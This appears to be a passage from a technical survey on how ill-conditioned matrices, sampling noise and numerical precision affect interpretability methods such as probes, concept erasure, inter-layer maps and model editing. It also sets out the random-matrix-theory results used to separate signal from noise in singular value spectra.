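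The 39% missing after float16 rounding reflects the instability of training far more than the information lost to rounding, because training amplifies almost any disturbance. In Yeung's controls, retraining on identical bytes recovered 100%. Retraining after changing one value in a million by the smallest step float32 allows, a far smaller disturbance than float16 rounding, recovered 70.5%. Retraining with a new random seed recovered 23.0%. Training ten times as long reduced the problem, raising agreement between seeds to 42.3%.

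Rounding to 4 bits loses information if a single scale covers a whole activation vector. If the largest coordinate is 600 and the levels run from −7 to 7, the levels are about 86 apart, and every coordinate with magnitude below about 43 becomes zero. This scheme recovered 15.6% of features, fewer than changing the seed did. Rescaling each coordinate by its own mean and spread before rounding raised the figure to 38.0%, still at 4 bits. Yeung found broadly the same pattern for linear probes and for steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

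Many researchers must choose between bfloat16 and float32, but there is little evidence to guide them. The comparisons by Duan and by Zhou and colleagues start from 16-bit models, so they don't address this choice. Yeung compared the two formats on GPT-2 and found that an existing autoencoder's features correlated at 0.998 between a float32 and a bfloat16 forward pass. That is reassuring for reading strong features with a fixed tool. None of these studies compares precisions for the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens, the singular values of Jacobians, or maps fitted between layers like those in *CAST*. In these cases, a conclusion about rank can depend on small singular values, the part of the spectrum that rounding changes most.

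## Methods that invert a nearly singular matrix

Many interpretability methods divide by a matrix's singular values, which gives the smallest ones the most influence. If $A = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ is square and has no zero singular values, its inverse is

$$A^{-1} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i u_i^\top .$$

The inverse recovers $x$ from $y = Ax$ by dividing the component of $y$ along each $u_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and using the result as the component along $v_i$. An error of 0.01 in $y$ along a $u_i$ with $\sigma_i = 0.001$ therefore becomes an error of 10 along $v_i$. If $x$ has length 1, the recovered vector points nearly along that $v_i$, whatever $x$ was.

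For matrices that aren't square or have zero singular values, methods use the pseudoinverse $A^\dagger$, which is the same sum without the terms whose singular values are zero. Singular values are rarely exactly zero, so software drops every term whose singular value is below a cutoff. A singular value just above the cutoff gets the largest multiplier in the sum, while one just below it contributes nothing.

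### Swapping two similar concepts

Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be unit vectors for two concepts, with cosine $\rho$, and let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$. The coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$ are the two coefficients that bring $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ as close as possible to an activation $h$. In terms of the dot products $a = v_s \cdot h$ and $b = v_t \cdot h$,

$$c_s = \frac{a - \rho b}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad c_t = \frac{b - \rho a}{1-\rho^2}.$$

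The singular values of $V$ are $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ and $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so the condition number is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$, which is about 6.2 at a cosine of 0.95 and about 45 at 0.999. If $h = v_s$, the coordinates are (1, 0). Adding an error of length 0.1 to $h$ in the direction $v_s - v_t$ changes them to (1.32, −0.32) at a cosine of 0.95 and to (3.24, −2.24) at 0.999. The dot products change by less than 0.02 in both cases, so a readout that only ranks concepts by dot product doesn't have this problem.

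*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on the Jacobian lens, uses these coordinates to exchange one concept for another. Its lens vectors are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, where $J_\ell$ is the averaged Jacobian for layer $\ell$, so there is one per vocabulary token. The method reads $c$, swaps its two entries to get $\sigma(c)$, and replaces $h$ with $h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$. For unit vectors, the formula simplifies to

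$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - 2(u \cdot h)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{v_s - v_t}{\lVert v_s - v_t\rVert}.$$

The swap is a reflection, so it leaves the length of $h$ unchanged and doesn't amplify errors in $h$. Even when the coordinates it uses are badly wrong, the large errors cancel.

Errors in the lens vectors, however, have more effect as the cosine approaches 1, because $u$ depends on the difference between the vectors. At a cosine of 0.999, two vectors of length 1 differ by 0.045. If each contains an independent error of length 0.01, the error in the difference is about a third of the difference itself, compared with about 4% at a cosine of 0.95. The cancellation also requires the vectors to have equal lengths. If one is twice as long as the other, a swap can lengthen an activation up to 5 times at 0.95 and up to 34 times at 0.999. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 before the swap avoids this.

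In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens vector for the chosen item with the vector for another item put the new item among the top five outputs in 88% of trials. The researchers also took concept vectors directly from activations and split each into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. Swaps succeeded in 59% of trials when they used the lens-vector combination and in 5% when they used the remainder. A serious numerical failure is very unlikely to produce an 88% success rate. But two sports may well have similar lens vectors, so the cosine similarity of each pair would help explain the failed swaps.

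### Maps fitted between layers

To fit a linear map between two layers, stack $N$ activations from the earlier layer as the rows of $X$ and the matching later activations as the rows of $Y$. Least squares minimises $\lVert XA - Y\rVert_F^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $X^\top X A = X^\top Y$, and therefore

$$A = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i\,(u_i^\top Y),$$

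where $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ come from the singular value decomposition of $X$. For centred data, $X^\top X$ is $N$ times the covariance, so every least-squares map contains an inverse covariance.

Suppose the later activations equal a true linear map of the earlier ones plus noise of standard deviation $s$ in each entry. The error in $A$ along $v_i$ is then about $s/\sigma_i$, which is largest in the directions where the earlier activations vary least. But $\sigma_i$ is $\sqrt N$ times the spread of these activations along $v_i$, so a typical activation has a component of about $\sigma_i/\sqrt N$ in that direction. The resulting error in the prediction is the product of the two, about $s/\sqrt N$, which is the same for every direction. A map can therefore predict well on new text even when its entries for the directions with small $\sigma_i$ are mostly noise.

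Forming $X^\top X$ squares the condition number, so if $X$ has a condition number of 10,000, the matrix to invert has a condition number of $10^8$. Multiplying that by float32's unit roundoff gives a rough bound of 6 on the relative error, so no digits of the result are guaranteed to be correct. Solvers that work directly from a factorisation of $X$ avoid the squaring.

Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert A\rVert_F^2$, which changes the solution to

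$$A_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y = \sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, v_i\,(u_i^\top Y).$$

Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient along each direction $v_i$ by a factor between 0 and 1. The noise along $v_i$ becomes $s\,\sigma_i/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$, which is at most $s/(2\sqrt\lambda)$. The table uses $\lambda = 100$ and $s = 1$.

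| $\sigma_i$ | Noise, least squares | Ridge factor | Noise, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The third column also shows that the ridge penalty can make a layer appear to discard input that it keeps. If a layer copied its input unchanged, least squares would return the identity, but ridge would return a map with singular values 0.99, 0.5, 0.0099 and 0.0001. Anyone who counted the singular values above 0.1 would wrongly conclude that the layer discards half its input.

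In an early use of fitted maps, *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) fitted maps without a penalty from each layer of a 48-layer GPT-2 to later layers, using one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each output coordinate had 1,600 coefficients, the width of the model, so there were fewer than six examples per coefficient. On 3,000 held-out sentences, the top token from the map to the last layer matched the model's final choice more often than the top token from the logit lens, which makes no correction. The difference was over 20 percentage points up to layer 44. These tests support the paper's claim that early layers often contain the final prediction. They don't test the maps' small singular values, which could be far from their true values with so few examples.

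Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, used ridge regression to fit linear maps between layers of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. They trained on 60% of 250,000 tokens and chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They then tested how well each map predicted individual sparse autoencoder features in the later layer. Maps to layer 10 from one or four layers earlier explained more than 95% of the variance of many features. Replacing activations at five of 256 positions with the output of a map across ten layers raised the model's perplexity only 7.1% as much as setting them to zero.

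They interpret a well-predicted feature as one that the residual stream carried forward linearly, and a poorly predicted one as the product of later, nonlinear computation. The second inference is weaker because ridge also shrinks features that the stream carries faithfully along low-variance directions. Rare features are the most likely to be affected.

Szablewski and Masiak also estimate the number of dimensions in the linear channel to layer 10, and get 2,198 from one layer back, 1,453 from seven and 1,291 from ten. They first whiten both sets of activations, multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance so that every direction has variance 1. The singular values of the whitened cross-covariance are the canonical correlations, and the estimate is that matrix's participation ratio. Whitening makes a direction with almost no variance count as much as the largest one. The participation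 ratio also measures how even the correlations are, regardless of their strength. If every correlation were 0.1, the ratio would be 2,304, the maximum, although the earlier layer would explain only 1% of the variance. The decline from 2,198 to 1,291 is therefore hard to interpret without the correlations.

### Why a good probe can have an arbitrary direction

A linear probe fitted by least squares is the same calculation with one output. Its weight vector is $w = C^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, z)$, where $C$ is the covariance of the activations $h$ and $z$ is the property to predict. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, $x_1$ with standard deviation 1 and $x_2$ equal to $x_1$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.01, and the property is $x_1$ itself. The weight vectors (10, −9) and (−9, 10) both give predictions whose correlation with the property is above 0.99, even though they point in nearly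 opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.99.

The weights in both vectors add up to 1 because the data determine the component along (1, 1), the direction in which the activations vary strongly. A moderate ridge penalty would return about (0.5, 0.5) every time. That vector would be reproducible, but the even split between the weights would come from the penalty rather than the model.

Real activations also contain many usable directions for one property. Iterative nullspace projection, an older method for removing a concept, trains a probe, projects out the directions it used, and repeats. *LEACE* (2023) reports that after 20 rounds on part-of-speech tags in BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the method had removed 360 dimensions, and a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common tag. There was therefore no single part-of-speech direction for a probe to find.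 Correlated concepts add another ambiguity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to use gender.

This problem doesn't undermine the probe's predictions on data like its training data, but it does make $w$ less reliable for steering the model, comparing concepts by cosine similarity, or looking up the tokens it favours. Refitting the probe on a second sample tests for the problem and takes little compute. If the two probes' predictions agree but their weight vectors have low cosine similarity, the data don't determine the direction. This check is worth making because *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the literature uses the hypothesis mainly as an assumption to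 justify probes and similar tools.

Steering can avoid the inverse by using the difference in means, $\delta = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z=1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z=0]$. The research group EleutherAI showed that this direction is optimal in the worst case for edits that add a vector. If the property in the two-coordinate example were whether $x_1$ is positive, $\delta$ would point almost exactly along (1, 1). The difference in means can still include a component for a correlated concept such as gender.

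### Whitening in concept erasure

LEACE removes a concept from activations so that no linear probe can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It whitens the activations, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the whitening. For a concept with two values, the formula for the general case reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{(C^{-1}\delta)^\top (h-\mu)}{\delta^\top C^{-1}\delta}.$$

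The method thus measures the concept with the least-squares probe $C^{-1}\delta$ and subtracts it along the difference in means $\delta$. Suppose two coordinates have variances 1 and 0.0001, and $\delta = (1, 0.01)$. Then $C^{-1}\delta = (1, 100)$, so the probe gives the second coordinate 100 times the weight of the first. A typical deviation of 0.01 in the second coordinate causes a correction of length 0.5. If that coordinate deviated by 1 on a different kind of text, the correction would have length 50.

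The formula in *LEACE* uses a pseudoinverse, which protects against directions with exactly zero variance but not against directions with very small variance. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs an example in which exact LEACE has to erase the entire representation, even though some of the covariances between the representation and the concept are small. This happens because the concept is a vector with as many dimensions as the representation, and the cross-covariance between the two is invertible. For embeddings learned from data, the paper uses a regularised variant.

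Inversion isn't necessary for complete linear erasure. Projecting out $\delta$ at a right angle also equalises the class means, which is all that linear erasure requires. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that a standard form of steering that deletes a concept is LEACE with the covariance set to the identity. The inverse only makes the average change smaller. (Neither approach is complete against nonlinear probes, which, as *MANCE* (2026) explains, can still use differences in variance between the classes.)

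The smaller change matters in practice. *LEACE* compares the method with SAL, an eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between activation coordinates, by using each to remove part-of-speech information at every layer. The covariances came from about four million tokens. The table gives the resulting prediction error in bits per byte, and its last row is a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

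| | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure of the same rank | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The paper concludes that using SAL alone would have overstated how much the models depend on part of speech. The same caution probably applies to the LEACE result for Pythia 12B. After erasure, that model did worse than the frequency baseline, and the loss of grammatical information seems unlikely to account for the full drop in performance.

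### The causal inner product

Each logit is $\lambda^\top\gamma$, where $\lambda$ is the final residual-stream vector and $\gamma$ is the token's unembedding vector, its row of $W_U$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the logits unchanged but can change the angles between unembedding vectors, so training doesn't determine those angles.

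Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by a principle: concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should be perpendicular. Under their assumptions, this leaves $d$ free parameters, one for each dimension of the model. They have no principle for choosing these and take the simplest option,

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma',$$

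with the covariance taken over the whole vocabulary. This amplifies the directions in which unembedding vectors vary least. There is no sampling error, since the vocabulary is the whole population, but very small eigenvalues would still be a problem.

In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, apart from blocks of related ones such as verb forms. Adding the male-to-female steering vector $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$ to final-layer vectors $\lambda$ raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" without changing that of "King" relative to "king". The second result partly follows from the first, because logits are linear in $\lambda$ and the change in "King" relative to "king" is therefore the steering strength times the causal inner product of the male-to-female and capitalization directions.

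*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that near-perpendicularity after whitening means little. Using the same inner product on Gemma 2B, it finds the same geometry for joy and sadness, which should be opposed, for categories of random words, and for an untrained unembedding matrix. If a model had at least as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens, whitening would make all token vectors perpendicular, up to a small correction for centring. Real models have fewer dimensions, but in 2,048 dimensions the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of just 0.022.

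Whitening isn't the only source of the pattern, however. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds similar hierarchical structure in Gemma 2B with and without whitening, and *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 tend to be nearly perpendicular under the ordinary Euclidean inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still takes near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are separable. Given the results for random words, the large values, such as the blocks in LLaMA-2, are better evidence than the near-zero ones.

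### Inverse covariance in model editing

ROME, an editing method from 2022, changes a fact by changing one MLP weight matrix $W$. It treats the matrix as a lookup table that turns a key $k$, the activation for a subject such as "United States", into a value $Wk$. To give the key $k_*$ a new value $v_*$ while disturbing other keys as little as possible, it adds the update that *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) writes as

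$$\Delta W = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*},$$

where $C$ is the covariance of ordinary keys. The inverse amplifies directions that ordinary keys rarely use, which is intentional, because changes there affect few other facts.

The denominator in ROME's update is a squared length, and therefore positive, if the same key is used throughout. ROME's original code mixed two versions of the key, one from the prompt alone and one averaged over random prefixes. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1 and 0.0001, and the two versions are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.0099). Their cosine similarity is 0.9998, but the denominator is 2 when the first version is used in both places and 0.01 when the two are mixed, which makes the update 200 times larger.

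*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) attributed the collapse of models after a single edit to this inconsistency. For GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after one edit was 26,085 among facts known to cause collapse and 74 among normal ones. With consistent keys, both were about 71. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) attributed sudden collapses during sequences of edits to the same cause.

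Models still degrade over long sequences of edits. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the condition number of the edited matrix in LLaMA-2 7B rises rapidly with the number of edits. The matrix's smallest singular value barely changes, so the rise comes from the largest. The table shows the largest singular value of the summed updates.

| Method | After 10 edits | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
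|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and also inverts a covariance matrix of keys. MEND uses a trained network to produce its updates instead, so inversion can't be the only cause of growth.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of performance after repeated edits to the condition number $\kappa$. They bound how far a key would have to move to keep its old value after an edit, and the bound grows with $\kappa$. But a running transformer only multiplies by $W$ and never solves for a key. The largest singular value is a more direct explanation, since a large one makes the layer's output too large in one direction. Their remedy shrinks any singular value of the summed update that exceeds the largest in the original matrix. After 100 MEMIT edits,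 it kept LLaMA-2 close to its original performance, while the unrestrained model had fallen to almost zero. The remedy reduces both the condition number and the largest singular value, so this result doesn't show which one is responsible.

In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead multiply $W$ by a rotation or reflection fitted to the new facts, which leaves every singular value unchanged. They report that this improves editing performance by 12% over existing methods and retains 96% of general abilities. The paper shows that random rotations preserve the norm and condition number equally well, but such rotations would scramble the layer's output, so stable singular values don't guarantee that the stored facts survive.

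Norms have also grown under later methods. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that, over sequences of up to 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the edited matrices grew to more than ten times their original norm with MEMIT and twice with AlphaEdit, which avoids disturbing existing keys. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, bound this growth using $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^\top$, where the columns of $K_0$ are the keys to preserve. $K_0K_0^\top$ acts like $\lambda I$ in ridge regression, so one edit adds at most $C_r/(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}})$ to the norm, where $C_r$ is the largest change in value that any edit requires. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if it also protects them.

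By contrast, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* derives exponential growth. It allows the old and new values to grow with the matrix, whereas Liu and colleagues hold $C_r$ fixed.

Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 sequential edits, but solving for all the edits together still worked at 10,000. The joint solution also inverts a key covariance, which suggests that the main problem is how updates accumulate rather than the inversion itself. The researchers derive a sequential update that in theory matches the joint solution exactly, but they warn that rounding errors can build up across edits.

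## What random noise does to singular values and singular vectors

Methods that invert a covariance matrix depend heavily on its smallest eigenvalues, which researchers estimate from a finite sample of activations. Sampling error makes the smallest estimates too small and the largest too large, even if the true eigenvalues are all equal. Random matrix theory predicts the size of this effect and how strong a real direction must be before a singular value decomposition can find it in noise.

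### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose activations have $d$ independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance is the identity, with condition number 1. Now take $N$ independent samples, with $c = d/N$ no greater than 1. When $d$ and $N$ are large, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance follow the density

$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi c\,\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = (1 \pm \sqrt c)^2,$$

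and almost none fall outside the two edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967. If the coordinates have variance $\sigma^2$, both edges are multiplied by $\sigma^2$, the form that *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as a reference for noise-like activations.

With twice as many samples as dimensions, $c = 0.5$ and the eigenvalues of the sample covariance run from 0.086 to 2.91. This gives a condition number of 34, which is due entirely to sampling.

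With 1,536 Gaussian samples at width 768, the sample variance along any one direction fixed in advance is typically off by less than 4%. But the eigenvectors depend on the sample, because they are the directions along which it varies most or least. A 768-dimensional space has enough directions that the sample variance along some of them will be almost three times the true variance.

| Samples per dimension | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Condition number | Participation ratio |
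|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | unbounded | 0.50 $d$ |
| 2 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 34 | 0.67 $d$ |
| 5 | 0.31 | 2.09 | 6.9 | 0.83 $d$ |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 3.7 | 0.91 $d$ |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.5 | 0.99 $d$ |

The participation ratio is $d/(1+c)$, so it is much less sensitive to sampling than the condition number. Yom Din and colleagues fitted maps between GPT-2 layers using between five and six samples per dimension. Even if the activations had equal variance in every direction, their sample covariance would have had a condition number of about 6.

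The samples have to be independent, and tokens from one passage usually aren't. If every run of ten tokens had nearly the same activation, 20 tokens per dimension would behave like two independent samples per dimension, and the condition number would be 34 rather than 2.5.

The same law describes a matrix of pure noise, such as a weight matrix before training. Let the matrix have $m$ rows and $n \ge m$ columns, with independent entries of variance $1/n$, and let $\beta = m/n$. Its singular values lie between $1-\sqrt\beta$ and $1+\sqrt\beta$. A square matrix has singular values from 0 to 2, while one with four times as many columns as rows has them from 0.5 to 1.5 and a condition number of 3. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) illustrates this dependence on shape with matrices of 4,000 rows and between 4,000 and 16,000 columns. Two layers can therefore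 differ in conditioning simply because their matrices have different shapes.

In a finite matrix, the largest singular value fluctuates around the edge, following the Tracy–Widom distribution. The fluctuations shrink as $d^{-2/3}$ and are around 0.01 for a square matrix of width 768. At that width, a value of 2.01 is unremarkable, but 2.1 would be hard to explain as noise.

The law also gives a better estimate than the worst-case bound of $\sigma_1/256$ for the false singular values that appear when a rank-one matrix is stored in bfloat16. If the entries have similar sizes and the rounding errors behave like independent noise, each error is about 0.15% of a typical entry, and the largest false singular value at width 768 is about $\sigma_1/9{,}000$.

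### When a weak signal becomes visible

Let $X$ be a $d \times d$ noise matrix whose entries have variance $1/d$, so that its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2. Suppose we add a signal $\theta\, u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors unrelated to the noise. For large matrices, the top singular vectors of the sum don't align even slightly with $u$ and $v$ until $\theta$ exceeds 1.

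Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found this kind of threshold for the eigenvalues of sample covariances. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, extended it to singular values and vectors, for many kinds of noise. They show that any singular value outside the noise range must lie close to a solution $z$ of

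$$\Big(\tfrac1d \operatorname{Tr}\, \tfrac{z}{z^2 I - XX^\top}\Big)\Big(\tfrac1d \operatorname{Tr}\, \tfrac{z}{z^2 I - X^\top X}\Big) = \frac{1}{\theta^2}.$$

The left side rises from near 0 for very large $z$ to 1 at the edge, $z = 2$. If $\theta > 1$, the right side is below 1 and there is one solution, $z = \theta + 1/\theta$. If $\theta < 1$, there is no solution outside the noise range, so the largest singular value stays at 2. When $\theta > 1$, the squared overlap (squared cosine) between each computed singular vector and the true one is $1 - 1/\theta^2$.

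| Signal strength $\theta$ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap, each vector | Angle from the true vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0 | 90° |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 | 65° |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 42° |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 30° |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 | 19° |
| 5 | 5.20 | 0.96 | 12° |

At $\theta = 1.5$ the top singular value is clearly above the noise, but the top singular vectors are 42° from the true ones. A list of the tokens that score highest along such a vector would mix signal with noise. At $\theta = 0.9$ the decomposition still returns a top vector, but it contains no information about the signal.

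At the threshold $\theta = 1$, the signal in a typical entry of a width-768 matrix is 28 times smaller than the noise. The decomposition can detect a signal just above this threshold because it combines information from almost 600,000 entries. It can recover the signal's strength more accurately than its direction. An observed singular value $y$ above 2 is larger than the true strength, which can be estimated as $\theta = (y + \sqrt{y^2-4})/2$. For example, an observed value of 2.5 gives a strength of 2.

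For a rectangular matrix the threshold is $\beta^{1/4}$. In the covariance example with two samples per dimension, a direction must have a variance above $1+\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.71$ to stand out when the others have variance 1. A direction with variance 1.5 has no visible effect on the largest eigenvalue. For a direction with variance 3, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formulas give a sample eigenvalue of 3.75 and a squared overlap of 0.7.

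These results depend on the type of noise. If $X$ is a random rotation instead of a matrix of independent entries, all its singular values equal 1 and there is no threshold. A signal with $\theta = 0.5$, which is undetectable with independent entries, then gives a top singular value of 1.28 and a squared overlap of 0.62.

### Which singular values to keep

It might seem natural to keep every component whose singular value is above the noise edge and drop the rest. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, show that this keeps too many if the aim is to reconstruct the signal matrix. For a square matrix, a component above the threshold has singular value $y = \theta + 1/\theta$ and vectors that are partly wrong. Keeping it gives a squared error of

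$$y^2 + \theta^2 - 2y\theta\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\theta^2}\Big) = 2 + \frac{3}{\theta^2},$$

and dropping it gives $\theta^2$. The two are equal at $\theta = \sqrt3$, where the observed singular value is $4/\sqrt3 \approx 2.309$. At $\theta = 1.5$, keeping the component costs 3.33 and dropping it costs 2.25, so it is better to drop a signal that is certainly there. Just above $\theta = 1$, keeping it costs about five times as much.

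For noise entries of standard deviation $s$, the cutoff is $2.309\sqrt d\, s$. If $s$ is unknown, Gavish and Donoho use 2.858 times the median singular value, assuming that the signal has low rank and so the median reflects only noise. For a matrix with twice as many columns as rows, they use 2.17 times the median. Their simulations with four noise distributions agreed well with the theory even for small matrices, but the fit was poor for a 50 × 50 matrix with four signal components, apparently because four is too many for a matrix of that size to count as low rank.

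This cutoff minimises reconstruction error rather than identifying which components are real, so a component below it may still be real. The median version also gives a cutoff for any matrix, even one without noise. The earlier 100-dimensional matrix, in which each singular value is 0.9 times the one before, contains no noise, but the rule keeps 40 components and discards 60.

*ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) gives a cutoff that can be used when the noise is correlated across rows or columns, without knowing the correlations. It still requires the singular values of the noise to have a limiting distribution with a finite upper edge.

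### Bounds that hold for any error

Rounding, averaging and the choice of prompts produce errors that may not look random. Two older results cover these cases. Weyl's inequality bounds how far an error matrix $E$ can move any singular value:

$$|\sigma_i(A+E) - \sigma_i(A)| \le \lVert E\rVert_2 .$$

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's proof uses a related inequality that holds for low-rank changes of any size. Adding a rank-$r$ matrix $P$ to $X$ can't move the singular values by more than $r$ places in the order, so $\sigma_{i+r}(X) \le \sigma_i(X+P) \le \sigma_{i-r}(X)$. One planted direction can therefore push at most one singular value above the old maximum, and pushing five above it requires at least five directions.

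Singular vectors have no such unconditional guarantee. Wedin's theorem bounds the largest angle $\Theta$ between the space of the top $k$ singular vectors before and after the error:

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\lVert E\rVert_2}{\delta}, \qquad \delta = \sigma_k(A) - \sigma_{k+1}(A+E),$$

provided that the gap $\delta$ is positive. A small error is therefore harmless only if it is small compared with the gap.

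These bounds are pessimistic for random noise. In the table above, the noise has a spectral norm of 2. At $\theta = 5$, the gap is 3 and Wedin's bound on the sine is 0.67, but the true value is 0.2. At $\theta = 1.5$, the gap is negative and the theorem gives no bound, although the real overlap is 0.56. The pessimism is necessary if nothing is known about the error, because an error of $-1.5\,uv^\top$ has a smaller spectral norm than the noise and would erase that signal.

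### Nearly equal singular values

Exact ties between singular values, which make the choice of singular vectors arbitrary, are rare in real matrices, but a near-tie is almost as bad. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and add 0.02 to every entry off the diagonal. The singular values barely change, but the first singular vector rotates by about 38° towards the second axis. The gap between the first two values is 0.01, and the error is larger than that.

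The plane spanned by the first two singular vectors tilts by less than 2°, because the gap between the second and third singular values is 0.9. So the data determine the plane well but hardly constrain the axes within it. Comparing the first singular vectors of two runs would suggest that the model's main direction had changed, even though the plane had barely moved. A sensible practice is to look for gaps in the spectrum and treat the vectors between two gaps as one subspace.

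Singular vectors are least stable in the noise range. A square random matrix of width 768 has 768 singular values between 0 and 2, with an average spacing of 0.0026, so very small errors mix neighbouring vectors. A top vector whose singular value is well above the noise range may be reproducible to within a degree or two, even when the 300th vector is different in every run.

### How trained weights depart from the random law

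Weight matrices start out random, and before training their singular values closely follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Departures from this law after training may therefore be a sign of learning, and finding them requires neither data nor a forward pass.

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, made this into a programme by studying image classifiers such as AlexNet. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) sorts the spectra into "5+1" phases. In the early ones the spectrum looks random, or has a few large spikes outside a bulk that is otherwise intact. *SETOL* (2025), a later theory in the same line, explains the spikes as what happens when some correlations enter a matrix of independent entries. Later phases lose the bulk gradually, and in the heavy-tailed phase the density of eigenvalues falls off as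 a power, $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. (The extra phase is rank collapse.)

Martin and Mahoney expected all large, well-trained networks to be heavy-tailed, and *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports that nearly all the large pretrained networks it examined were. *Diffract* (2026), which studies language models adapted to new domains, reports that $\alpha$ usually falls between 1.5 and 5 and that better models tend to have smaller values. As Martin and Mahoney note, a heavy-tailed spectrum has no size scale that separates signal from noise, so the conditions for Gavish and Donoho's cutoff rule don't hold.

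### The smallest singular values

Most of this work looked at large outliers. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) examined both the largest and smallest singular values in three pretrained language models (BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B). Query matrices, which compute the vectors that attention compares with each token's key, departed most clearly from the distribution expected for a random matrix. Attention output matrices stayed close to that distribution in all three models. Several MLP matrices had outliers below its lower edge as well as above its upper edge.

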